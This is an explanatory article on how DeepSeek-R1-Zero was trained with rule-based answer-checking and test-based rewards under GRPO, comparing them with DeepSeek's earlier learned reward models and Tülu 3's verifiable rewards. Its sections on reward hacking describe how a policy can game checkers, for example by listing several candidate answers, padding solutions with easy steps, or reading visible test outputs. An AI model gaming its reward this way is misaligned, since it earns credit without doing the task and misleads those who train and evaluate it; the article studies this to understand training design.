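# Rule-based accuracy and format rewards in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

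## Rewards, reward models and reward hacking in language-model training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek started from a model that had only learned to continue text and applied reinforcement learning to it directly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. R1-Zero's scores came from fixed rules. The accuracy rules compared the final answer with a stored correct answer, or ran the model's code against tests. The format rules checked whether the reasoning was inside the required tags. This training used no worked solutions and no second neural network to grade responses.

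DeepSeek (2025) announced DeepSeek-R1, the better-known sister model of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on 20 January 2025, and described both models in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September. In the headline result, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers took a majority vote over 16 answers. The size of this improvement from such a simple reward is the main reason to examine the reward closely.

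### R1-Zero and R1

The two names are easy to mix up, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to know what the rule-based reward achieved.

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. A base model does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model from Meta that received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, executive orders and calendar facts. Developers usually correct this behavior with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero because Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples of reasoning might limit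 what the model would try.

The result reasoned well and read badly. It mixed English and Chinese within a single response, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added several stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
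3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 involved reasoning and the rest covered things like writing and translation.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, in which neural networks scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of general answers while rules still scored the reasoning tasks.

R1's additional training did little for competition mathematics. Guo and colleagues report that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 77.9% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). R1 gained far more on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges answers to everyday requests. It scored 87.6%, against 24.7% for R1-Zero. Because R1 had so much other training, its success as a chatbot is poor evidence about the rule-based reward, and R1-Zero's results are better evidence.

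### The training loop

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. At each point in a response, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. The policy therefore usually writes different responses when given the same question twice, and reinforcement learning depends on some being better than others.

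In each training step, the software samples several responses to each question. Each response receives a score, which is its reward. The training program then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make responses with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. The next step uses the updated policy. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or 512 responses per step. Late in training, a response could be up to 65,536 tokens long.

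Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular next tokens in an example text, whereas reinforcement learning scores whole responses with a reward and also pushes the model away from bad ones. Reinforcement learning needs a person or program that can recognise a good response, but nobody has to write one in advance.

The loop can only strengthen responses that the policy produces, so if no sampled response to a hard problem is correct, there is no correct response to reinforce. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had reported a hint of this a year earlier, in a much smaller model. After reinforcement learning, the model's most common answer across many attempts was right more often, but the share of problems it solved at least once did not grow. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that training had mostly made the model favor correct responses it could already produce. The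 experiment does not establish whether this holds for a model as large as R1-Zero after far longer training.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The loop does not specify how large each adjustment should be. The reward alone cannot determine this, because a correct answer earns 1 whether the policy usually gets the question right or rarely does, and a rare success is more important to reinforce. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy normally does on the question, so that it can reinforce responses that do better than that.

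The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a value model, a second neural network that learns to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. The value model takes up a lot of memory because, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), it is often as large as the policy itself, and both have to be held in memory. The reward is also hard to predict from a partial response, because in a long piece of reasoning the policy may follow a wrong approach for a page and then correct itself.

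Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The policy's own attempts show how hard the question is, so no network has to predict it. For response *i* in a group of *G* responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage is

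**A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)**

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. If one response in a group is correct and the rest are wrong, the correct one gets a large positive advantage. If nearly all are correct, each correct response gets a small one and the odd failure gets a strong push downwards.

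The advantage applies to the response as a whole, so training reinforces pointless steps in a correct response and makes good steps in a wrong response less likely. Much of this should average out over thousands of questions, but the algorithm cannot identify the good steps in any single response.

When every response in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, whether the responses were all right or all wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a practical remedy, which is to collect responses with nonzero advantages in a buffer and update the model only when the buffer is full. More broadly, questions have to be hard enough for the policy to fail sometimes and easy enough for it to succeed sometimes.

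GRPO has two safeguards against overly large changes to the policy. Clipping limits how much the training objective can gain from changing a response's probability in one update, so a lucky batch does not change the policy too much. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, based on a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

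DeepSeek had already used GRPO on its general-purpose models V2 and V3 before R1-Zero, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) records. GRPO does not seem to be essential to good performance. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a set of competition problems, using a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues for GRPO mostly on the grounds that it needs less memory, computation and tuning. GRPO also works with rewards from any source, and R1-Zero differed from much earlier work in where its rewards came from.

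### Where the score comes from

A model might be asked, "A train covers 150 km in 2 hours and 30 minutes. What is its average speed?" The answer is 60 km/h. A developer can score the model's responses with a checker, a neural reward model or a model-based verifier.

A checker is a program that applies fixed rules to decide whether a response is correct. For the train question, it would extract the final answer and compare it with the stored reference answer, "60 km/h". For a programming task, it would run the code against a set of tests. The resulting score is a rule-based reward, meaning that a fixed program with no learned parameters computes it. R1-Zero's reward had two rule-based parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer or the code was correct, and the format reward on whether the response used the required tags.

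A checker scores only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning can still earn the full accuracy reward. For example, a response might treat 2 hours 30 minutes as 2.3 hours, get about 65, and then "round" to 60. Checkers can also score the answer itself incorrectly. "1 km per minute" is correct, but a checker that compares text character by character will reject it, which is a false negative. A false positive occurs when a checker searches the whole response for "60" and accepts one that mentions the 60 minutes in an hour but concludes with 65 km/h.

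A neural reward model is a network trained on examples to score responses. It typically has no reference answer to compare with, so its score is an estimate of quality from the text alone. An outcome model gives one score to the whole response. It might score a tidy, confident derivation of the wrong answer, 65 km/h, quite highly if such derivations were usually right in its training examples. A process model scores each step, and a good one would give the mistaken conversion to 2.3 hours a low score even if the response later reached the correct answer, 60 km/h, by accident. Step scores provide more information than a checker does, but their usefulness depends on how accurately the network scores each step. The main advantage of neural reward models is that they can score anything, including a letter of condolence, for which no reference answer could exist.

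A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and judges whether the response agrees with the reference. It would probably accept "1 km per minute". DeepSeek used its V3 model this way when collecting fine-tuning examples for R1, and prompted it to write an analysis and then a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". *DeepSeek-R1* calls this a "generative reward model", which blurs the useful distinction between a verifier that is given the right answer and a model that has the harder task of judging quality unaided. The verifier is still a neural network, though, and a response could mislead it.

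The train question is a verifiable task, meaning that a program can reliably check the result. Much of school mathematics is verifiable, and so is code with good tests. Essays are not, and neither are mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, even though a proof is either valid or not. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training questions because their correctness was too hard to determine. Lambert treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a separate method from the older practice of training on human preferences.

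### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing what the scoring was meant to measure. The carelessly written checker described earlier, which searches the whole response for "60", has such a flaw. Sooner or later the policy will produce a response that lists 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 km/h as possible speeds, and the checker will accept it. The response gets a positive advantage whenever others in its group fail, so such lists become a little more common, and after enough steps the policy may answer every question with a list. The average reward rises throughout, but the policy gets no better at arithmetic.

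Reward hacking doesn't require any intention to cheat, because training makes any high-scoring text more likely. A single false positive is a mistake by the checker, not reward hacking. Hacking starts when the policy can earn reward more easily by triggering the mistake than by solving the problem, because training then reinforces responses that trigger it. Under GRPO, the damaging errors are those that favour some responses in a group over others, since an error that raises every score by the same amount cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean.

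GRPO offers little protection against reward hacking. *DeepSeekMath* conceded that the training methods of the time, including GRPO, depended entirely on the reward signal, although nobody could guarantee its reliability on complex tasks. The KL penalty slows the policy's drift from the reference model, but it applies whether the policy is finding better solutions or better ways to exploit the reward.

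Any scorer can have flaws that a policy can exploit, but a developer can read the rules of a rule-based checker and fix them. A neural reward model's flaws lie in its learned parameters, and developers often notice one only after the policy has started to exploit it. Guo and colleagues argue that model-based rewards become easier to exploit as training goes on, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for not using neural reward models on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks.

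## DeepSeek's learned reward models before R1-Zero, 2023 to 2024

DeepSeek had a lot of experience with neural reward models before it decided against them for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* cites two of the company's earlier projects as evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, and both used a trained network to supply the reward. In a third project, on code, DeepSeek compared a trained network with raw test results as the source of reward and chose the network.

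In all three projects, the researchers already had a program that could check final answers or run tests. They used it to label a large set of responses, then trained a reward model on the labels to score the policy's responses. R1-Zero's training dropped the reward model and used the checker to score responses directly, which raises the question of why DeepSeek had earlier thought the reward model was worth adding.

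### Step labels without human graders

A process reward model can show where a solution went wrong, but training one requires marking every step as good or bad. For competition mathematics, human labels are expensive because the annotators must be fairly good at mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced the labels automatically. Peiyi Wang, the first author, worked on the project as an intern at DeepSeek, and six of the nine authors later co-authored *DeepSeek-R1*.

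Their starting point was a definition: a step is good if a solver can still reach the correct answer from it. To label a step, the software cuts the solution off after that step and passes it to another language model, the completer, which writes N different endings. A checker then compares the final answer of each ending with the reference answer. The researchers tried two ways of turning the results into a label:

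**hard label = 1 if at least one ending reaches the reference answer, otherwise 0**

**soft label = (number of endings that reach the reference answer) / N**

Suppose a solution to the train question begins by wrongly converting 2 hours 30 minutes to 2.3 hours, and the completer writes eight endings from there. Seven give about 65 km/h, and one corrects the conversion and gets the correct answer, 60 km/h. The step's soft label is 1/8, which seems about right for a bad step, but its hard label is 1, the same as for a perfect step.

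Such lucky recoveries seem to have happened in practice. The researchers hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When a completer with 70 billion parameters wrote four endings per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. With more endings, the hard labels became less accurate, which the researchers attributed to false positives, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. The researchers still trained on hard labels, because these fit a standard language-modelling pipeline and the finished model performed about as well with either kind. The 86% figure probably overstates the accuracy of the training labels, because the completer that produced them had only 7 billion parameters and wrote eight endings per step, and much of the training set came from MATH, a collection of harder competition problems.

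The method also required a lot of computation. The training set held around 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and the completer had to write eight endings for every step of every solution, which came to millions of endings. The researchers acknowledged this but still expected the method to cost far less than human graders.

They then used the process model as the reward in PPO, with a score at the end of each step, and compared it with an outcome model. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of two small models solved after each kind of training. In rejection sampling, a model writes several solutions, a rule keeps those with the correct answer, and the model learns to imitate them.

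| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| + rejection sampling | 79.0 | 29.9 | 68.5 | 19.9 |
| + PPO with outcome model | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| + PPO with process model | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

The process model beat the outcome model in all four columns, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, which is decent evidence that a network works better when it scores steps instead of whole responses. The table doesn't show whether a network works better than the checker, because it has no row for PPO with the checker's verdict as the reward. Rejection sampling does use the checker, but it only trains the model to imitate successes and doesn't train it to avoid failures.

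The researchers also used the reward model to pick the best of 256 solutions to the same problem, with less favourable results. On a sample of 500 MATH problems, this was more accurate than taking the most common answer before reinforcement learning (37.3% against 35.1%), but less accurate afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). On GSM8K the reward model kept a one-point lead. The researchers' explanation was that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy. They suggested alternating between training the two, and left that for later work.

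### GRPO with a learned reward

DeepSeek took up the suggestion two months later in *DeepSeekMath*, where it first used GRPO. The reward came from a neural network trained on data that the researchers built with Math-Shepherd's method. They argued that GRPO suited learned reward models particularly well because these models are usually trained on comparisons between responses to the same question, which GRPO also compares.

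The policy was an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, generating 64 responses to each question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. (R1-Zero's limit was eventually 64 times as high.) Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark whose questions were not part of the reinforcement learning.

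The researchers tried both outcome supervision, with rewards from an outcome model, and process supervision, with rewards from a process model. Under process supervision, the algorithm normalises a step's score against all the step scores in the group, R:

**normalised score of a step = (score − mean(R)) / std(R)**

The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and every later step in the response. If a solution goes wrong at step four, the bad score lowers the advantage of the tokens in steps one to four, which led to the mistake, but not of the tokens that come after it. This is a finer signal than a single score per response. The formula also implies that adding more steps with above-average scores raises the advantage of earlier tokens, so a policy could in principle exploit it by padding its solutions with safe, easy steps.

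On a smaller model of 1.3 billion parameters, process supervision gave better results than outcome supervision, as it had in *Math-Shepherd*. The same experiments compared rewards from a "Rule", which only checked the answer, with rewards from a "Model". The researchers used online rejection sampling for the "Rule" rewards, in which the current policy generates the solutions and training reinforces every correct one equally. They used GRPO for the "Model" rewards, and it performed better.

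This comparison doesn't establish that learned rewards are better than rules, because GRPO differed from rejection sampling in two ways. It used graded scores from a neural network, and it also made low-scoring responses less likely, which rejection sampling cannot do. *DeepSeekMath* attributes GRPO's advantage to reinforcing and penalizing responses by varying amounts. But GRPO would also penalize wrong responses if its reward came from a rule. Running GRPO with a rule-based reward, as R1-Zero later did, would have separated the two explanations, but *DeepSeekMath* doesn't include that run among the methods it compares.

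After a period of policy training, the researchers sampled new responses from the policy and used them to build training data for the reward model. They continued training the reward model on this data, mixed with 10% of the older data so that it would retain what it had learned. They also made the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty, then resumed policy training with the updated reward model. Two rounds of this significantly improved the 7-billion-parameter policy, with most of the gain coming in the first round.

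The stale reward model was a real problem, and retraining it helped. But retraining required a second training process alongside the first, and *DeepSeek-R1* later gave this as one reason for not using a neural reward model. In February 2024, the researchers still proposed to improve rewards only by building better reward models, which would handle unfamiliar questions, reflect their own uncertainty and provide reliable step scores more efficiently. They did not expect human labels to solve the problem either, noting that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known set of human-graded solution steps, were wrong.

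### The argument against raw test results

The obvious rule-based reward for code is 1 if the policy's program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Zhu, Guo and colleagues considered this reward in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (June 2024) but rejected it.

For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, DeepSeek trained a reward model on the results of programming tests and used its scores in GRPO instead of the raw 0-or-1 test results. Some programming tasks had only a few tests, which a wrong program could pass, so DeepSeek called the raw signal potentially "noisy and sub-optimal". The roughly 40,000 training prompts covered both code and mathematics, and the preference data for mathematics came from reference answers.

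It is not obvious how the network could be more accurate than the faulty test results it learned from.

Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts a list, and none of its tests contains the same number twice. A program that sorts the list but removes duplicates will pass. Other tasks in the training set may have tests that catch this mistake, and a network that has seen many such failures could give the program a low score even though it passed. Good tests on some tasks can therefore make up for missing tests on others, but only if the gaps differ from task to task. If hardly any task tests for duplicates, the network will learn not to penalize programs that remove them.

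Zhu and colleagues also tested the argument. They trained one policy with the reward model and another with the raw signal, then evaluated both on two in-house sets of problems, one in English and one in Chinese, from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. They report that the reward model "clearly outperforms" the raw signal, and they used the reward model in all their later experiments.

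This is the most direct evidence for a learned reward in DeepSeek's published work before R1-Zero. It deserves some weight because it compares the two rewards on the same kind of task, and the simpler method did worse. Still, the evidence is a chart of one model family's results on private test sets. The tasks also had thin test coverage, and the comparison doesn't include the option of writing more tests. It also doesn't show what happens in a much longer run, where the policy has more time to find flaws in the reward model. R1-Zero's code reward went back to using test results directly.

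Two months after DeepSeek-Coder-V2, DeepSeek did train a policy on a checker's verdicts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren et al., 2024) describes a theorem prover trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from Lean, a formal language in which software can verify every step of a proof. The finished system, which also searched through many possible proofs, solved 63.5% of the high-school-level problems in miniF2F. Lean is much less likely to accept a wrong proof than three tests are to pass a wrong program. The two projects are consistent if DeepSeek's researchers objected only to unreliable checkers.

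### Verifiable rewards get a name

Meanwhile, researchers elsewhere were also replacing reward models with rules. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) gave the approach its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3, a family of open models, on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released it with its training data and code in November 2024.

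Lambert and colleagues' method keeps the usual setup for training on human preferences, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 if a response is verifiably correct and 0 if it isn't. They used roughly 30,000 prompts. Half came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the other half asked the model to follow instructions that a program could check. They credited earlier work that had used the idea for mathematics alone, as well as related work on code, and extended it to several skills as one stage in training a general-purpose model.

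RLVR played a smaller part in Tülu 3 than rule-based rewards would in R1-Zero. It came last, after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and its effects were mostly modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%. The 405-billion-parameter model went from 59.9% to 67.3% on MATH, but about half of that gain recovered what it had lost during preference training. These results would not have led a reader in November 2024 to expect a jump like R1-Zero's on the AIME.

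In an experiment directly relevant to DeepSeek's choice, Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's score to the verifiable reward on GSM8K. The combination did worse than the verifiable reward alone and gave noisier results, and they advised against it in a heading that reads "Do Not Use the Scores from RM."

This result looks like the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues had found five months earlier, perhaps because the two reward models had learned different things. The reward model in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* had learned to predict correctness from test results, and it replaced tests that missed many errors. The one in *Tülu 3* had learned general preferences between responses, and it was added to a checker that compared two numbers, so it had little to correct. A learned reward seems more likely to help when the checker is poor and the reward model has learned what the checker is supposed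 to measure.

Even Tülu 3 still made some use of a reward model. It was trained with PPO, which needs a value model, and the best results came when the value model was initialized from a general reward model. That network no longer set the reward, but it still affected how strongly training reinforced each response. R1-Zero was trained with GRPO, which has no value model, so there was nothing to initialize this way.

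### The split in DeepSeek-V3

By the end of December 2024, DeepSeek had changed its position on code. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning in which rules supplied the reward for questions that rules could check, and neural networks supplied it for the rest. For mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find and check it. For LeetCode problems, the reward came from running the code on tests, the signal that Zhu and colleagues had found inferior in June.

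DeepSeek scored responses to all other questions with a reward model trained from V3's fine-tuned checkpoints. If a question had a free-form reference answer, which a simple rule could not match reliably, the model assessed whether the response agreed with it. Requests for creative writing and other questions with no correct answer had no reference, so the model scored the response based on the question alone.

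The report argues that rules are more reliable because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It offers no experiment in support, and its account of the rewards doesn't mention the earlier comparison on code. It is plausible that a strict comparison of two numbers is harder to exploit than a neural network, but that wouldn't make rules safe to optimise without limit. *Tülu 3* had described over-optimisation against verifiable rewards a month earlier. As the KL penalty got weaker and the model moved further from its starting point, its average score across all benchmarks tended to drop. Some of the clearest cases involved the instruction-following prompts, whose rewards also came from rules.

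DeepSeek also kept trying to make learned rewards safer. The training data for V3's reward model included both each score and the reasoning behind it, which DeepSeek said reduced the risk of reward hacking on specific tasks. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also used V3 to judge responses and had it vote several times. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model can tell better responses from worse ones, V3 scored 87.0%. With six votes it scored 89.6%, slightly ahead of the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 88.7%.

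DeepSeek used learned reward networks in 2023 and combined them with rules in V3. R1-Zero, published in January 2025, kept only the rule-based half of V3's reward system. However, V3's fine-tuning data included reasoning examples from an internal version of R1, so R1's development was already well under way when DeepSeek finished V3. For the same reason, the publication dates don't show that DeepSeek got the idea of rule-based rewards from *Tülu 3*, and the two groups may well have arrived at it separately.

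## How R1-Zero's accuracy reward checked answers

The January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* described the accuracy reward in one short paragraph with two examples. For mathematics problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that rules could check it. For LeetCode problems, a compiler gave feedback based on predefined tests. The paragraph did not state the number of questions or the reward values. It also did not mention science or logic, although DeepSeek listed both among the subjects of R1's own reinforcement learning.

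Most of the detail comes from the supplement that Guo and colleagues published with the *Nature* article in September 2025. They sort the reasoning questions into four types:

| Type | Questions | Required answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Comparison with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | A program, or a corrected program | Tests |
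| STEM (science) | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Comparison with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Automatic, with few details |

A fifth row lists 66,000 general questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, which DeepSeek used only for R1.

The table may not match R1-Zero's questions exactly, because the article cites it when describing R1's first round of reinforcement learning, not R1-Zero's training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that round used the same process as R1-Zero, so the table is still the best available guide. But Guo and colleagues mention only mathematics, code and logic when they describe R1-Zero's rewards in the article.

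### Matching a mathematical answer

The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, ranging from regional contests to international Olympiads. They averaged 122 tokens, or a few sentences, and covered algebra, calculus, probability and geometry. A response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't.

Matching is harder than it sounds because there are many ways to write the same answer. One of the supplement's examples of an answer is x² + 3x − 2. Suppose this is the reference answer to the following question: a rectangle measures x + 1 by x + 2, and someone cuts out a piece with an area of 4, so what area is left? A response ends with (x + 1)(x + 2) − 4 in a box. This is correct, but it looks nothing like the reference. A good checker would handle it in three steps:

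1. **Extraction.** The program finds the box and copies its contents. Answers such as fractions often contain braces of their own in LaTeX, the notation models use for mathematics, so the program has to find the brace that closes the box and not just the next one.
2. **Parsing.** The program turns the copied text into a mathematical object, in this case a product of two sums, minus 4.
3. **Comparison.** The program subtracts the reference answer and simplifies. Here (x + 1)(x + 2) − 4 − (x² + 3x − 2) expands to x² + 3x + 2 − 4 − x² − 3x + 2, which is 0. The answers are equal, and the response earns 1.

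A program that compared the two answers character by character would have given it 0.

To compare equations, the checker also has to test whether one is a constant multiple of the other. The supplement's example, y = 2x + 1, describes the same line as 2x − y + 1 = 0. Moving everything to one side gives y − 2x − 1 for the first equation and 2x − y + 1 for the second. Their difference isn't 0, but one is −1 times the other. For decimals, the checker's designers must decide how much rounding to allow, for instance whether 0.333 counts as 1/3.

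Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell which of these rules R1-Zero's checker applied, because DeepSeek released the models' weights and the code for running them but not the program that scored answers during training. A diagram in the supplement labels that program "Answer Matcher". Guo and colleagues report using SymPy, an open-source Python library for symbolic mathematics, for two other tasks. They used it to parse and compare answers when they selected R1-Zero's responses for R1's "cold-start" data, the few thousand examples in R1's first round of fine-tuning. They also used it to grade mathematics benchmarks, with a program that reads the answer from the box, rounds numbers where necessary and compares the result with the correct answer. It would have been natural to use the same tools in R1-Zero's training, but the supplement doesn't confirm this.

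It is also unclear how R1-Zero learned to put its answers in a box. The standard text that DeepSeek put around each training question doesn't mention one. DeepSeek's benchmark prompts for mathematics end with an instruction to use a box, and the training questions may have ended the same way.

### The effect of an all-or-nothing reward

A reward of 1 or 0 makes GRPO's advantage formula very simple. Suppose a share *p* of the responses in a group are correct. The mean reward is then *p* and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so, leaving the format reward aside:

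**advantage of a correct response = √((1 − p) / p)**

**advantage of a wrong response = −√(p / (1 − p))**

If only one of the 16 responses to a question is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong response gets −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If 15 are correct, each gets 0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. In each case, a wrong response gets the same advantage whether its only error is a sign in the last line or it is nonsense from the start.

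The policy learns nothing from groups in which every response is correct, and these groups become more common as it improves. On MATH, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels. If a policy gets a question right 95% of the time, all 16 of its responses will be correct in 44% of groups (0.95 to the power of 16). R1-Zero had more room to learn on the hardest level, where its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek used MATH here for testing rather than training, but easy training questions would have stopped being useful for the same reason. This fits Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the main requirements are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

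### Why DeepSeek left out proofs

The mathematics set contains no proofs, which Guo and colleagues considered too difficult to check. A proof has no final answer to put in a box, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines.

Requiring a final answer that a rule can check excludes a lot of advanced mathematics. Olympiad graders mark written arguments, so an Olympiad problem is usable only if it also ends in a number or a formula. Even then, the checker tests only that final answer and not the argument behind it.

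For example, the supplement prints a problem from R1's fine-tuning data that defines S_n as the smallest possible value of a certain sum of *n* square roots, and asks for the one positive integer *n* that makes S_n an integer. The solution is that S_n = √(n⁴ + 289), which is exactly 145 when *n* = 12. A human grader would want a proof that the sum cannot be any smaller, and an argument that no other *n* works. A checker only tests whether the final answer is 12. A response could therefore guess the formula from a sketch, try values of *n* until S_n is an integer, and stop there, because the problem states that there is only one such *n*.

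Software can completely check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which DeepSeek's theorem prover used in 2024. The supplement doesn't list any formal proofs among the questions, and DeepSeek didn't find ways to reward proofs written in ordinary prose until its later models.

### Running code against tests

Each contest problem came with a description, limits on input size, and several sample inputs and outputs. The policy had to write a complete function or program, which the training software ran on hidden tests. If the policy could see the tests, it could write a program that looked up the expected outputs.

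The tests covered speed as well as correctness. For example, a problem might ask whether a list of 100,000 numbers contains two that add up to zero. A program that tries every pair is correct, but it may need about five billion additions and will probably run out of time, even though it would finish quickly on a short list.

The bug-fixing problems came from real issues reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The policy received a description of the issue, the faulty code and a set of unit tests, each of which checks one piece of the code's behaviour. The faulty code failed some or all of the tests, and the corrected code had to pass every one. The number of these problems is uncertain because the supplement's text gives 8,000 in addition to 17,000 contest problems, while the table gives 17,000 for both kinds together.

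Guo and colleagues give no values for the code reward, though they state that the reward was 1 or 0 for mathematics and binary for science. A program that passed nine of ten tests might have earned 0 or 0.9. Partial credit would let the policy learn from a group of 16 programs that all fail, since some fail fewer tests than others, but it would also reward programs that handle only the easy cases. The supplement describes the goal as passing the full set of tests, which suggests that the reward was all or nothing.

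### Writing the tests

A code reward is only as good as its tests. In June 2024, Zhu and colleagues had preferred a trained reward model to raw test results, partly because some problems had too few tests. The supplement describes another remedy, which is to write more. DeepSeek did this for R1's cold-start data, using 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two contest websites that don't publish their original tests. The work had three stages:

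1. DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier language model, wrote Python programs that generated test inputs for each problem.
2. The researchers used submissions known to be correct to find and discard invalid tests, on which even these submissions gave the wrong output.
3. They used submissions known to be wrong to select the tests that exposed their mistakes.

The prompt for V2.5 specified inputs that were large, varied and "adversarial", and included a worked example. The example problem involves counting certain substrings in strings of up to 100,000 letters, where neighbouring letters in a substring must be close together in the alphabet. Some of the sample generators produce random strings, while others produce one letter repeated throughout, two letters alternating, or letters in alphabetical order. These patterned strings are there to catch slow programs that random strings would miss. A slow program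 that abandons a substring at the first pair of letters too far apart will finish quickly on random text, where such pairs are common, but may run out of time on a string of one repeated letter, which has none.

The second stage protects against false negatives, because a faulty test would reject correct programs. The third protects against false positives, but only for mistakes that appear in the collected wrong submissions. During reinforcement learning, a policy writes a huge number of programs and may make a mistake that none of those submissions contain.

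The supplement doesn't say whether R1-Zero's code reward used tests made this way. It describes the hidden tests for the 17,000 contest problems as comprehensive but doesn't give their source. DeepSeek-V2.5 is older than V3, the model family on which R1-Zero was based, so the method could have been ready in time, but this is a guess. DeepSeek certainly selected the cold-start data later, since it chose from responses R1-Zero had written.

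### The cost of checking

R1-Zero's training required a very large number of checks. At 512 responses per step, 10,400 steps come to about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek generated them in batches of 8,192, which makes 650 batches in roughly 198 hours, or one every 18 minutes on average. (These totals are arithmetic from the published settings.)

Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but running thousands of programs on large inputs takes much longer. Guo and colleagues note that the rule-based scoring tended to be slow, even though it used no GPU memory. Their software scored some responses while it was still generating or processing others, so that the 512 GPUs wouldn't sit idle.

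Slow checks also limited what DeepSeek could train on. Guo and colleagues say in the article that they made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluation took so long. The results are consistent with this, since R1-Zero's lead over DeepSeek-V3 was much larger on code that a program can check quickly. R1-Zero solved 50.0% of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, against 36.2% for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, it solved 43.2%, against 42.0% for V3. V3 had also been fine-tuned, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

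### Multiple-choice science

The science questions were 46.5% chemistry, 30.7% biology and 15.5% physics, with the rest on subjects such as medicine. Their answers were much easier to check than mathematical expressions because the program only had to match the option chosen in the response against the correct one.

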